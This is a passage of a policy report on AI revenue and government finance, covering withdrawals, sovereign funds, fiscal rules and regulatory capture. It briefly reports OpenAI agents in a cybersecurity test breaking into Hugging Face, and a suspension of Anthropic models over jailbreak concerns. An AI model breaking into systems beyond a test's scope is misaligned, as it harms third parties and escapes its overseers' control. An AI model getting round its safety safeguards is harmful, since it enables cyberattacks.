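Countries that borrow in their own currency can best afford a pause. The US government can always make payments in dollars because its central bank can create them, though creating too many risks inflation. In fiscal 2020, during the pandemic, it ran a deficit of about $3.1 trillion and still borrowed at very low interest rates. It now collects about $5 trillion a year. Even if AI supplied 30 percent of that, losing all the AI revenue for a year would cost about $1.5 trillion, half the 2020 deficit. Federal deficits are already close to $2 trillion a year and interest rates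 are higher than in 2020, so the extra borrowing would be expensive, but the government could easily afford a pause of a few months.

South Korea also borrows mainly in its own currency and has moderate debt, although a fall in chip exports could weaken the won and make imports more expensive just as tax receipts dropped. California cannot issue a currency. Bahrain owes much of its debt in dollars and must repay $2.7 billion in each of the next two years and $4.5 billion in 2029. So the government with the most power to withdraw the leading AI systems has the weakest budgetary excuse for delay. It could also lend to governments hurt by its decision, as the Emirates lent to Bahrain, and those governments would then have less reason to lobby against a withdrawal.

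## Savings funds and fiscal rules that separate spending from windfalls

Investors kept buying Kuwait's bonds in 2026, even while a blockade trapped its oil, largely because the country had saved so much. A government with a lot of AI revenue could likewise save the money instead of adding it to the regular budget. It would then have no wages or pensions to cut when the revenue stopped, and the unfilled gap in the withdrawal formula would be close to zero. But voters and ministries usually want to spend a windfall, so some governments have adopted fiscal rules that limit how much of it they can use.

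### Norway

The Norwegian state pays its net income from oil and gas into a sovereign wealth fund, which invests only abroad, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Parliament passes a budget that would run a deficit without oil money, and a transfer from the fund covers it. Since 2001 a fiscal rule has limited that transfer, over time, to the return the government expects the fund to earn after inflation. The limit was 4 percent of the fund's value until 2017 and has been 3 percent since. An extra 100 billion kroner of oil income therefore adds only 3 billion a year to spending, and the transfers would continue if the oil income stopped.

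The limit is a percentage, so spending can grow whenever the fund does. The fund more than doubled in four years and reached 22,683 billion kroner ($2.3 trillion) in June 2026. For 2027 the government proposed to use 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion kroner (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

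Nicolai Tangen (2026), chief executive of Norway's oil fund, said in *The Finance Speech* that the fund pays for a quarter of the national budget. That is roughly what Norway spends on hospitals, the armed forces, transport, higher education and research combined. The budget now depends on the value of foreign shares and bonds rather than on each year's oil income.

### Chile

Chile's government earns money from copper through the state mining company Codelco and taxes on private mines, and the price of copper can double or halve within a few years. Since 2001 the government has based its spending on the long-run price instead of the current one. Each year, independent experts forecast the average price over the next ten years, and the finance ministry discards the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The ministry also asks experts to help estimate what the economy would produce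 in a normal year. It then calculates the revenue the state would collect in such a year at that copper price, and sets spending to meet a target, originally a surplus of 1 percent of GDP.

Chile's 2008 budget assumed a long-run copper price of $1.37 a pound, while copper sold for more than $3 during most of that year. The government saved the difference despite protests, and by the end of 2008 its stabilization fund held about $20 billion. When the global financial crisis cut copper revenue in 2009, the government withdrew about $9 billion and increased spending during the recession.

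Chile has followed the rule less strictly since then. Governments face no penalty for missing their own targets, and successive ones loosened the target and ran deficits. Public debt rose from about 4 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 40 percent in 2024.

An expert panel would find it harder to estimate long-run AI revenue than long-run copper prices, because copper has more than a century of price history. Experts relying on the ten years to 2025 would have put the normal combined profit of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix below 100 trillion won a year. The Korean finance ministry expects 638 trillion won for 2026, and nobody knows which figure is closer to normal.

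### California

California's main reserve has fixed rules for deposits and withdrawals, which voters added to the state constitution in 2014. Each year the state must set aside 1.5 percent of General Fund revenue, plus any capital-gains tax above 8 percent of General Fund tax revenue. Half of this money goes toward paying off debt until 2030, and the rest goes into the reserve. Once the reserve reaches 10 percent of General Fund tax revenue, further deposits pay for infrastructure instead. Legislators can withdraw money only after the governor declares a budget emergency, and they can take no more than half of the balance in the first year.

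With capital-gains revenue at its current $22 billion to $23 billion a year, the formula puts only about $3 billion a year into the reserve. A 30 percent drop in income tax would cost the state about $46 billion, or about 14 years of deposits at that rate. The formula also treats tax on technology workers' stock pay as ordinary revenue, although that tax depends on share prices too.

### The same windfall under different rules

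Suppose a government collects $25 billion a year from AI for five years, then withdraws the AI systems and loses all of that revenue. Under a rule like Chile's, its experts estimate long-run AI revenue at $10 billion a year. Under a formula like California's, it saves half of any AI revenue above $10 billion a year until its reserve reaches $10 billion. These figures exclude investment returns.

| Rule | AI money spent in year five | Savings after five years | How long the savings could replace that spending |
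|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $25 billion | None | Not at all |
| Capped reserve, as in California | $25 billion | $10 billion | About five months |
| Long-run estimate, as in Chile | $10 billion | $75 billion | Seven and a half years |
| 3 percent of the fund, as in Norway | $3 billion | $118 billion | Indefinitely, if the fund earns 3 percent after inflation |

The capped reserve fills before the end of the second year, and after that the government spends everything it collects. The Norwegian rule protects the budget best, but under it the government gives up more than $20 billion a year that it could have used for schools, clinics or tax cuts. A poor country might reasonably decide that building clinics now is worth more than earning a 3 percent return abroad.

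### Do the rules change what governments do?

Naotaka Sugawara studied 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012 for the International Monetary Fund and found that swings in government spending were 13 percent smaller in countries with stabilization funds. Part of that difference may arise because governments that already keep spending steady are more likely to set up funds. An earlier IMF study by Jeffrey Davis and colleagues found that some countries kept spending from rising and falling with resource revenue even before they had a fund. A 2008 IMF study by Rolando Ossowski and colleagues found that funds and fiscal rules had no significant effect on how oil producers managed their budgets.

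Researchers can separate the effect of a fiscal rule from the character of the government when governments don't choose the rule themselves. In Italy, the national government imposed deficit limits on towns in 1999 and exempted those with fewer than 5,000 residents in 2001. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just above and below that line, before and after the change. The exempt towns ran larger deficits and collected less tax. So a rule can restrain a government that would otherwise spend more, at least when a higher authority enforces it.

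National governments have no higher authority of that kind, and they can often get around a rule by making optimistic forecasts. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget forecasts in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, especially in booms. Chile's forecasts were not, which he credits to the independent panels. Avoiding this bias would matter even more for AI revenue, because a finance ministry that believes the boom is permanent would see no windfall to save.

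### Nigeria's Excess Crude Account

Nigeria set up the Excess Crude Account in 2004. The government based each budget on a cautious oil price and was supposed to save the extra revenue when oil sold for more. The account held about $20 billion by the end of 2008 and helped cover the budget when oil prices collapsed. By mid-2010 it held less than $4 billion, although oil had recovered to more than $70 a barrel. Oil sold for over $100 for most of the time from 2011 to mid-2014, yet the account held only a few billion dollars when prices fell again. By late 2022 less than $1 million was left.

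Nigeria's oil savings account had a weak legal basis. The constitution requires the federal government to share oil revenue with the 36 states, and state governors argued that the government had no right to save their share. Presidents and governors could agree on payouts without asking parliament. Parliament could also reduce savings by raising the oil price assumed in the budget. The governors who wanted the money were under pressure from voters with urgent needs, but not from the future citizens who would have benefited from saving it.

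### Kuwait in exile

Kuwait began investing oil money through London in 1953, and a 1976 law required the government to save 10 percent of its annual revenue. When Iraq invaded in August 1990, Kuwait immediately lost its oil income but had about $100 billion abroad. The United States and Britain froze these assets within hours to keep them from Iraq, then let the exiled government use them.

Kuwait's government, in exile in Saudi Arabia, paid allowances to Kuwaitis who had fled and contributed about $16 billion to the United States' war costs. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in 1991, so Kuwait had to pay for years of repairs before its oil income recovered. It also borrowed $5.5 billion from foreign banks, which could see that it had the means to repay. The war and reconstruction used up more than half of its savings.

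The money was available because Kuwait held it abroad, in investments that did not depend on Kuwaiti oil, and because two friendly governments allowed Kuwait to use it. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter from Norway's central bank to the finance ministry, repeats an expert council's warning that foreign governments could in an extreme case confiscate the Norwegian fund's assets.

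### South Korea's Future Fund

In December 2026 South Korea's National Assembly approved the Future Fund, which will probably start with 201.5 trillion won, or about a quarter of the 2027 budget. According to the Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), most of the money, 158.5 trillion won, is what the government calls windfall revenue, meaning tax receipts above their long-term trend. Another 39.2 trillion is excess revenue, meaning receipts above the official forecast.

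*Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026) reports that the trend depends on the average growth of national tax revenue over the past ten years. Projected revenue above the trend goes into the fund, and when revenue falls below it, the government can move money back to the regular budget. A long boom would raise the trend. If revenue grew 5 percent a year for nine years and 40 percent in the tenth, average growth would be 8.5 percent, so the government would treat more of the next year's revenue as normal.

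The fund's opening balance also overstates how much South Korea is saving. Expected revenue for 2027 exceeds the budget by only about 56 trillion won. If the fund kept more than that from the year's income, the rest of the government would have to borrow the difference. Adding the 39.2 trillion won of excess revenue brings the new savings to about 95 trillion won, less than half of the opening balance.

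Ministers want to spend the money on young people, regional development, education and seven industries that include AI and biotech. It will also pay for AI-related "megaprojects", according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). The budget minister, Park Hong-geun, argued against using the money "to maintain fiscal soundness in a passive manner", Prokerala's *Chip boom* (2026) reported. If the projects succeed, they could raise tax revenue for decades. But in an AI slump, a government that had invested its tax revenue from AI chips in more AI projects would lose both the revenue and much of the investment.

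The main opposition party, the People Power Party, wanted to repay government debt instead. In a compromise, the Assembly let ministers change only 20 percent of the fund's spending without its approval, down from 30 percent, and allowed the fund to use surplus money to redeem government bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

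The value of repaying debt does not depend on AI, an advantage that neither side seems to have mentioned. If South Korea redeemed 200 trillion won of bonds paying 3.5 percent, it would save 7 trillion won a year in interest whatever happened to chip prices. The government could borrow the money again in an emergency, although lenders might ask for higher interest. Cash in a fund would be easier to use if ministers had not already spent it.

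Park reports that Lee Tae-suk of the state-funded Korea Development Institute called for new fiscal institutions because the windfall is unusually large and uncertain. Lee thought the fund could protect long-term investments from sudden cuts, but warned that it could also scatter public money across separate pots and give policymakers too much discretion. For example, the government will stop giving local education offices a fixed 20.79 percent of domestic tax revenue and put the savings into the fund. Jun reports that education officials and civic groups objected because the formula had guaranteed the offices a share of any windfall.

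### AI shares in Norway's fund

At the end of June 2026, 72.1 percent of the Norwegian fund was in shares, and technology companies made up 32.2 percent of those shares, or about 23 percent of the whole fund. The largest holding was Nvidia, which designs AI chips. The fund's 1.28 percent stake in Nvidia was worth $62 billion, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026).

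Norway's fund earned 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026. Ten holdings brought in almost half of that, and nine of them were chipmakers or makers of chipmaking equipment, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). Samsung Electronics and SK hynix contributed the most. Norway therefore profits from the same two companies as the Korean treasury, and it would lose money in the same slump.

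In its *Stress testing* report, Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank unit that runs the fund, tested what would happen if AI raised productivity less than investors expect. Shares would fall 53 percent, bonds would gain 10 percent as central banks cut interest rates, and the fund as a whole would lose 35 percent. A similar test a year earlier estimated an 18 percent loss. A 35 percent fall from the fund's June 2026 value would leave about 14,700 billion kroner, and 3 percent of that is 442 billion. The 2027 budget uses about 616 billion. Norway could adjust over several years, because the rule allows higher spending in a crisis, but it would eventually have to replace or cut roughly 174 billion a year.

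Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported that by early November the fund had already lost about 8 percent in just over four months, mainly on American companies. According to Moja Norwegia, the finance ministry says annual spending should be clearly below 3 percent of the fund in good times, to leave a buffer for crises. With spending at 2.7 percent, a 10 percent fall in the fund's value would raise that share to 3 percent and use up the buffer.

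Tangen described a worse case, similar to the crash that began in 1929, in which shares lose 80 percent of their value. The rule would then allow about 290 billion kroner a year, half of what the 2026 budget uses, and tax revenue might fall at the same time.

Norges Bank acknowledges that many of the largest companies it owns depend on the same factors, and lists returns on AI infrastructure, access to advanced chips and American technology regulation. An American order to withdraw a leading AI system would be a regulatory shock.

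Even so, the central bank advises against limiting how much of one company, sector or country the fund can hold. It argues that a limit on technology companies would miss others whose share prices also depend on AI, and that limits on single companies have lowered returns. Limiting each company to 0.25 percent of the index would have reduced the average annual return since 1994 slightly, from 8.80 to 8.67 percent, without making returns steadier. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg also accepts the risk and thinks the fund has to take part in both rises and falls (Nag and Gjerde, 2026, *Frykter ikke boblesprekk*).

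That is a reasonable position for a fund meant to last for generations, which can wait for prices to recover, but not for a government that needs the money to get through an AI withdrawal. The Gulf funds' stakes in AI developers raise the same problem, because a withdrawal could reduce the value of some of the savings that protected Gulf governments when the strait closed.

### What a fund for an AI withdrawal should hold

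In the main example of the withdrawal formula, a $25 billion loss leaves a $15 billion gap. A separate $15 billion fund in cash or short-term bonds would close the gap and lower the chance of disaster needed to justify withdrawal from 3.5 to 2 percent. If the government invested the fund as Norway does and lost 35 percent, it would have only $9.75 billion, leaving a $5.25 billion gap and a threshold of about 2.5 percent. To have $15 billion after such a loss, it would need to start with about $23 billion.

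The fund's bonds lose between 5 and 15 percent in the other three crises that Norges Bank Investment Management modeled, which start with trade conflict, government debt or failed harvests. Short-term bonds from several governments would lose less, because a bond that matures within a year repays its full value soon even if interest rates rise. South Korea would also do better with foreign bonds than with its own. The won would probably weaken if chip exports fell, and each dollar of foreign bonds would then pay for more Korean pensions.

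A permanent withdrawal would require a much larger fund. If new taxes took five years to replace the $25 billion, the gap might be $25 billion in the first year and shrink by $5 billion a year, for a total of $75 billion, or nine months of the government's spending. Norway has saved more than ten years of spending, while South Korea's fund would cover about three months, even if ministers spent none of it on anything else.

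The government would also need quick access to the money. Singapore's opium replacement fund could not have provided this because it paid out only interest, and California's rule that only half the balance can be spent in the first year could cause a similar problem. A legislature could instead authorize payments in advance, for example a fixed monthly sum that starts when regulators order an AI system withdrawn and stops when the system returns or new taxes take effect. Ministers would then not have to ask for emergency money during the same two weeks they were deciding whether to act.

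## How governments regulate industries they profit from, including AI

A government that earns money from an industry may regulate it leniently long before any emergency, even if a reserve fund would protect its budget from a shutdown. Researchers have found signs of leniency toward publicly owned power plants and hospitals, while the evidence on state cigarette companies is mixed. The US government now charges for allowing AI chip sales to China that it once banned, and politicians from both parties want it to own part of the leading AI companies. California has much more AI revenue at stake, but it has still regulated the industry and sued one of the largest AI companies.

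### Publicly owned plants and hospitals

Many American cities own power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which must obey the same environmental laws as private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities, using data on about 4,100 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011 and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for size, earlier violations, local incomes and differences between states.

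Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely than private ones to break air-pollution rules in a given year. Roughly 11 in 100 facilities broke them each year, so the difference was about one facility in 100. Public facilities were also about 20 percent more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29 percent more failures to test the water or report the results.

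Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones for breaking air pollution rules. Regulators also took formal action slightly less often against public water utilities than private ones, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the analysis included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities no longer had significantly more violations than private ones.

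Their explanation is political. A private company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, but the manager of a city utility must persuade politicians to raise bills. A regulator who fines a city takes money from the same residents the rule protects, and cannot credibly threaten to close their only water supply. Public agencies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, then won an exemption from Congress.

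Local governments owned most of these public facilities, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules. The regulators therefore rarely received any of a facility's income, so their leniency must have had other causes. A federal government that owned part of an AI company would also have a financial motive for leniency. But it would have more leverage over the company than it has over a city, because a fine would fall mainly on private shareholders and many customers could switch to a competitor.

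### State cigarette companies

At least 17 countries, plus Taiwan, own shares in tobacco companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). As owners, these governments earn more when people smoke more. Most other governments also profit from smoking through excise taxes, but those taxes discourage smoking by raising the price.

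The Chinese government gives its state monopoly, China Tobacco, a seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy and includes the company's employees in its delegations to meetings on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Ethiopia signed that treaty in 2004, but its parliament took 11 years to approve it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the state's ownership of the country's only cigarette producer among the reasons for the delay, along with weak political commitment.

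Thailand's government owns a cigarette company but has raised tobacco taxes and required plain packaging and graphic warnings. The company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022. The Examination reports that Thailand keeps the company off the committee that sets tobacco policy.

*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, a study of 30 countries, did not find significantly more industry interference in health policy where the state owned a tobacco company, contrary to its hypothesis. Few of the countries had state companies, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Privatization does not by itself ensure effective regulation. Smoking boomed in several former Soviet countries after they sold their state tobacco monopolies without passing effective tobacco laws.

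*State-ownership of tobacco industry* (Hogg, Hill and Collin, 2016) describes three views of the conflict between owning a tobacco company and regulating it. Some writers think a state that owns a cigarette company can never regulate it properly, while others think the outcome depends on how the government is organized. A few suggest that a state could order its company to sell fewer cigarettes, much as the Nordic alcohol monopolies limit drinking. The paper favors laws that separate tobacco control from oversight of the company. The contrast between China and Thailand supports that advice, although Thailand may just have had politicians who cared more about health.

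### The tobacco bond of 2003

In 1998 the big American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. They agreed to make annual payments forever, which were estimated to total $206 billion by 2025. Philip Morris paid a little more than half of each year's total.

In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers into thinking that "light" cigarettes were safer. State law required the company to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal, so that the smokers could collect the award if it lost again. Philip Morris said the bond could bankrupt it and that it might miss a payment of roughly $2.5 billion it owed the states on April 15.

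On April 7, attorneys general from 37 states and territories (Associated Press, 2003) asked Byron to set a bond that would not endanger the payments. They said they were protecting the states and their citizens, not Philip Morris. In their brief, they warned of "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall" (summarized by the Washington State Office of the Attorney General). They also argued that a bankruptcy would hurt the smokers, who might then never collect. At the same time, they threatened to sue Philip Morris if it did not pay.

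Byron cut the bond on April 14 to a $6 billion note plus $800 million in cash payments, and Philip Morris paid the states. An appeals court later ruled that he had no authority to reduce the bond, and in August he restored the full $12 billion. In September the Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the lower amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*. The same court overturned the verdict four to two in 2005 because federal regulators had allowed the "light" label. An appeals court revived the case in 2014, but the Illinois Supreme Court ended it in 2015, and the smokers never received the $10.1 billion.

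The attorneys general acted within weeks to protect a payment equal to only about half a percent of the roughly $500 billion that state governments spent from their general funds that year. But it was due in eight days, many states already had budget deficits, and 17 states had sold some $19 billion in bonds that they planned to repay from the settlement. Those states had already taken cash for future payments, as Peru had with its guano. Virginia canceled a $767 million sale of such bonds that April, Governing reported.

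The size of a state's potential loss doesn't explain whether it joined the brief to lower Philip Morris's appeals bond. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, but did not sign, and neither did New York, Texas or Florida, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Maine, which was due $20 million, refused because the brief took the company's warning at face value. Philip Morris's parent company had earned more than $11 billion the year before.

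The stated reasons are also open to doubt. The brief said that more than half of the settlement money went to public health programs that year. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* cited a finding that only 4 percent went to preventing smoking. Both figures can be right because medical care for the poor counts as public health spending.

This tobacco case is the closest precedent for officials who have to act fast when lost revenue is at stake, but nobody was asking the states to take cigarettes off the market. The states wanted to ease a financial burden on the company, and Byron had his own reasons to avoid a bankruptcy, so the brief may not have changed his decision. In an AI emergency, a company could make a similar threat, for example that a long suspension would bankrupt it and end its tax payments. It would be sensible for governments to respond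 as Maine did and check the company's accounts before believing it.

### A charge on chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China, on national security grounds. That August it agreed to license the sales if the companies paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump extended the arrangement to the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, at a 25 percent share.

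The government now collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States for a security review before sending them to China. A January 2026 proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of chips not meant for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

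This detour has a legal purpose, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licenses, but a president can impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service (2026) analyzed whether the arrangement complies with these laws. An article in Lawfare argues that the arrangement is illegal because a percentage of sales is a fee, whatever the government calls it.

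Like the pass fee on Malwa opium, the charge depends on the government's control of the route to the customer.

Trump defended the first deal by calling the chip "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025). Supporters of the sales also argue that China will develop its own chips faster if it cannot buy American ones, and that taxpayers should share in a profit that exists only because the government grants a license. Critics reply that the money does nothing to reduce the danger. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune that risking national security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". According to a statement quoted by Windows Central, the government could not treat the same exports as both a threat and "a revenue opportunity".

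Whether the charge makes a sale worthwhile depends partly on who pays it. Suppose a $1 billion shipment does $200 million of damage to American security and brings the treasury $250 million. If Chinese buyers pay the charge through higher prices, the United States gains $250 million, which exceeds the damage even before counting Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia pays it out of its own profits, the charge is mostly a transfer within the United States and does little to offset the damage.

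The revenue has been too small to explain the policy. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the tariff raised at most about $600 million, or 0.05 percent of quarterly federal revenue. Lobbying and diplomacy are better explanations. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government eased the rules after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The revenue may have been more a way to defend the decision than a reason for it.

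The administration also licensed only 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to sell to China, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But the approvals included chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

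Beijing did more than Washington to limit sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The American government already owns shares in Intel and other companies, and in 2026 politicians from both parties proposed that it also take stakes in AI developers. In June, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner of the companies, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under the plan, companies would donate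 shares to a fund that could pay dividends to households.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes Altman's reported offer to give the government 5 percent of OpenAI if the other leading AI companies each do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would instead require the companies to transfer half of their shares, and the money would support health care, education and housing.

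Sanders argues that companies built AI from the writing, art and other work of the whole population, so the public deserves part of the profits. If the public owned shares, it would also gain when a company's value rises, even if accounting keeps the company's taxable profit low. If AI reduces wages, a fund could give people an income that doesn't depend on having a job. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil savings for decades.

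Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) makes the main case against such a fund. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, foreign competition and their own trouble making a profit. Giving up 5 percent of its shares might be a cheap way for OpenAI to get that protection, especially if voters came to count on the dividends.

Some of the harm could occur even if the government owned no stake in the companies. Singh and Reuel argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (2025) that countries whose economies depend on technology companies may avoid strict oversight because the companies can threaten to leave. Their example is Singapore, where the technology industry supplied 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024. They propose a framework but do not test it. A stake could weaken the threat to leave, since the government would still own its shares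 if the company moved.

A government stake in Anthropic and OpenAI would hardly affect the federal budget at June 2026 prices. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, slightly above OpenAI, so 5 percent of both would be worth nearly $90 billion. If the companies paid out 3 percent of their value each year, which neither is likely to do soon, the government would receive about $2.6 billion, or roughly $20 per household. Half of both companies would bring in about $26 billion, or half a percent of federal revenue.

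The fall in the stake's value would be a bigger problem. If a withdrawal halved the value of both companies, the government would lose about $44 billion on paper with a 5 percent stake and nearly $440 billion with 50 percent. The government could still pay pensions. But PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that the White House has called the government's Intel shares a "direct windfall for American taxpayers", and a president who takes credit for a gain would find it awkward to order something that wiped it out.

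### Voting rights and arm's-length funds

Two common remedies are to give the government non-voting shares and to put an independent manager in charge of them. Non-voting shares would keep politicians from running the company, for example to favor their allies. But the government would still have a financial interest in the company, because non-voting shares lose as much value in a shutdown as voting shares do.

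Votes might even help in an emergency, because a government that held half of them could press the board to suspend a system the same day, without first proving its case in court. But it could also use them to keep the system running, so the benefit depends on who is in office.

Putting the shares in an independent fund modeled on Norway's, with managers who do not answer to the president, would do more to limit the government's conflict of interest. The managers could gradually sell the AI shares and buy other investments, so that the public kept the gains while the government's financial interest in any one company shrank. The companies might object, because they would lose any protection the government's stake had given them.

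The U.S. government could also get control without a financial interest. In 2025 it received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters, but pays no dividend. A golden share in an AI developer could carry the right to order a pause, and because it would earn nothing, officials would have no income from it to protect.

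Thailand's approach to tobacco suggests separating regulators from the officials who manage the state's investments, as well as separating the money. The US Commerce Department currently does both jobs. In May 2026 it agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to IBM and other companies in exchange for shares, and it also decides which AI chips companies may export. If it acquired shares in OpenAI, Congress could give an outside agency the power to order OpenAI's products withdrawn.

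### California's laws and lawsuit

California's dependence on AI revenue ought to make it one of the more lenient regulators, and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 seemed to fit that expectation. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut those models down fully. Newsom's veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

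A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The state kept the requirements that cost companies less and dropped the shutdown requirement, which would matter most in an emergency. Companies' heavy lobbying against SB 1047 probably explains the change better than the state budget does.

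California's lawsuit against OpenAI is stronger evidence against the dependence theory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, and California would tax the gains of employees and investors who live there, so a lawsuit that lowered the share price would reduce the state's tax revenue.

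California's attorney general is elected separately and does not write the state budget. That may explain why the state can sue a company whose success helps pay for its hospitals, and it fits the advice to keep regulators apart from the people who need the revenue. But most of the attorneys general who tried to protect the tobacco payments in 2003 were also elected, so this cannot be the whole explanation. California's attorney general did not sign their brief, even though the state had the most to lose. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack, so California did not have to choose quickly between revenue and safety.

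### Withdrawals ordered so far

Several governments have ordered AI services blocked or suspended, usually for only a few weeks or months. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. In February 2025 South Korea suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for about two months, also over personal data. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualized images of real people.

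None of these governments had much money at stake, because the companies were foreign and probably paid them little tax. South Korea's AI revenue comes from chips, and suspending a Chinese app did not endanger it. Each order also affected users in only one country and left the models running everywhere else.

The closest thing to a true withdrawal happened in California. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars and never restarted the taxi service.

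The department took three weeks to act, compared with two weeks in the suspect AI agent scenario, even though it was dealing with only one company and a clear accident. Cruise was losing billions of dollars, so the state gave up hardly any tax revenue. The department could also act without going to court first because companies need a permit to run driverless taxis in California. OpenAI does not need a permit to offer a chatbot there.

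## Where AI revenue differs from resource revenue

California's suspension of Cruise took 950 cars off the road. The US government caused a much larger withdrawal in June 2026, when it ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both off for everyone to be sure of complying. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as cyberattacks. They lifted the order on June 30 after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

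The suspension probably cost the treasury almost nothing, because customers could use other models in the meantime. An oil state that closes its wells has no such fallback, so withdrawing a single AI system should be easier than giving up oil. Stopping all advanced AI could be harder, because idle chips lose value and much of the economy uses what they produce.

### Switching to another model

Anthropic kept selling its older models, including Opus 4.8, throughout the suspension, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Its programming tool, Claude Code, ran on those models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) forecast a revenue run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $93 billion in May 2027, unchanged from the forecast before the order. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reported that the actual run rate rose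 from $47 billion to $65 billion over a few months that included the suspension, though it might have risen faster without it.

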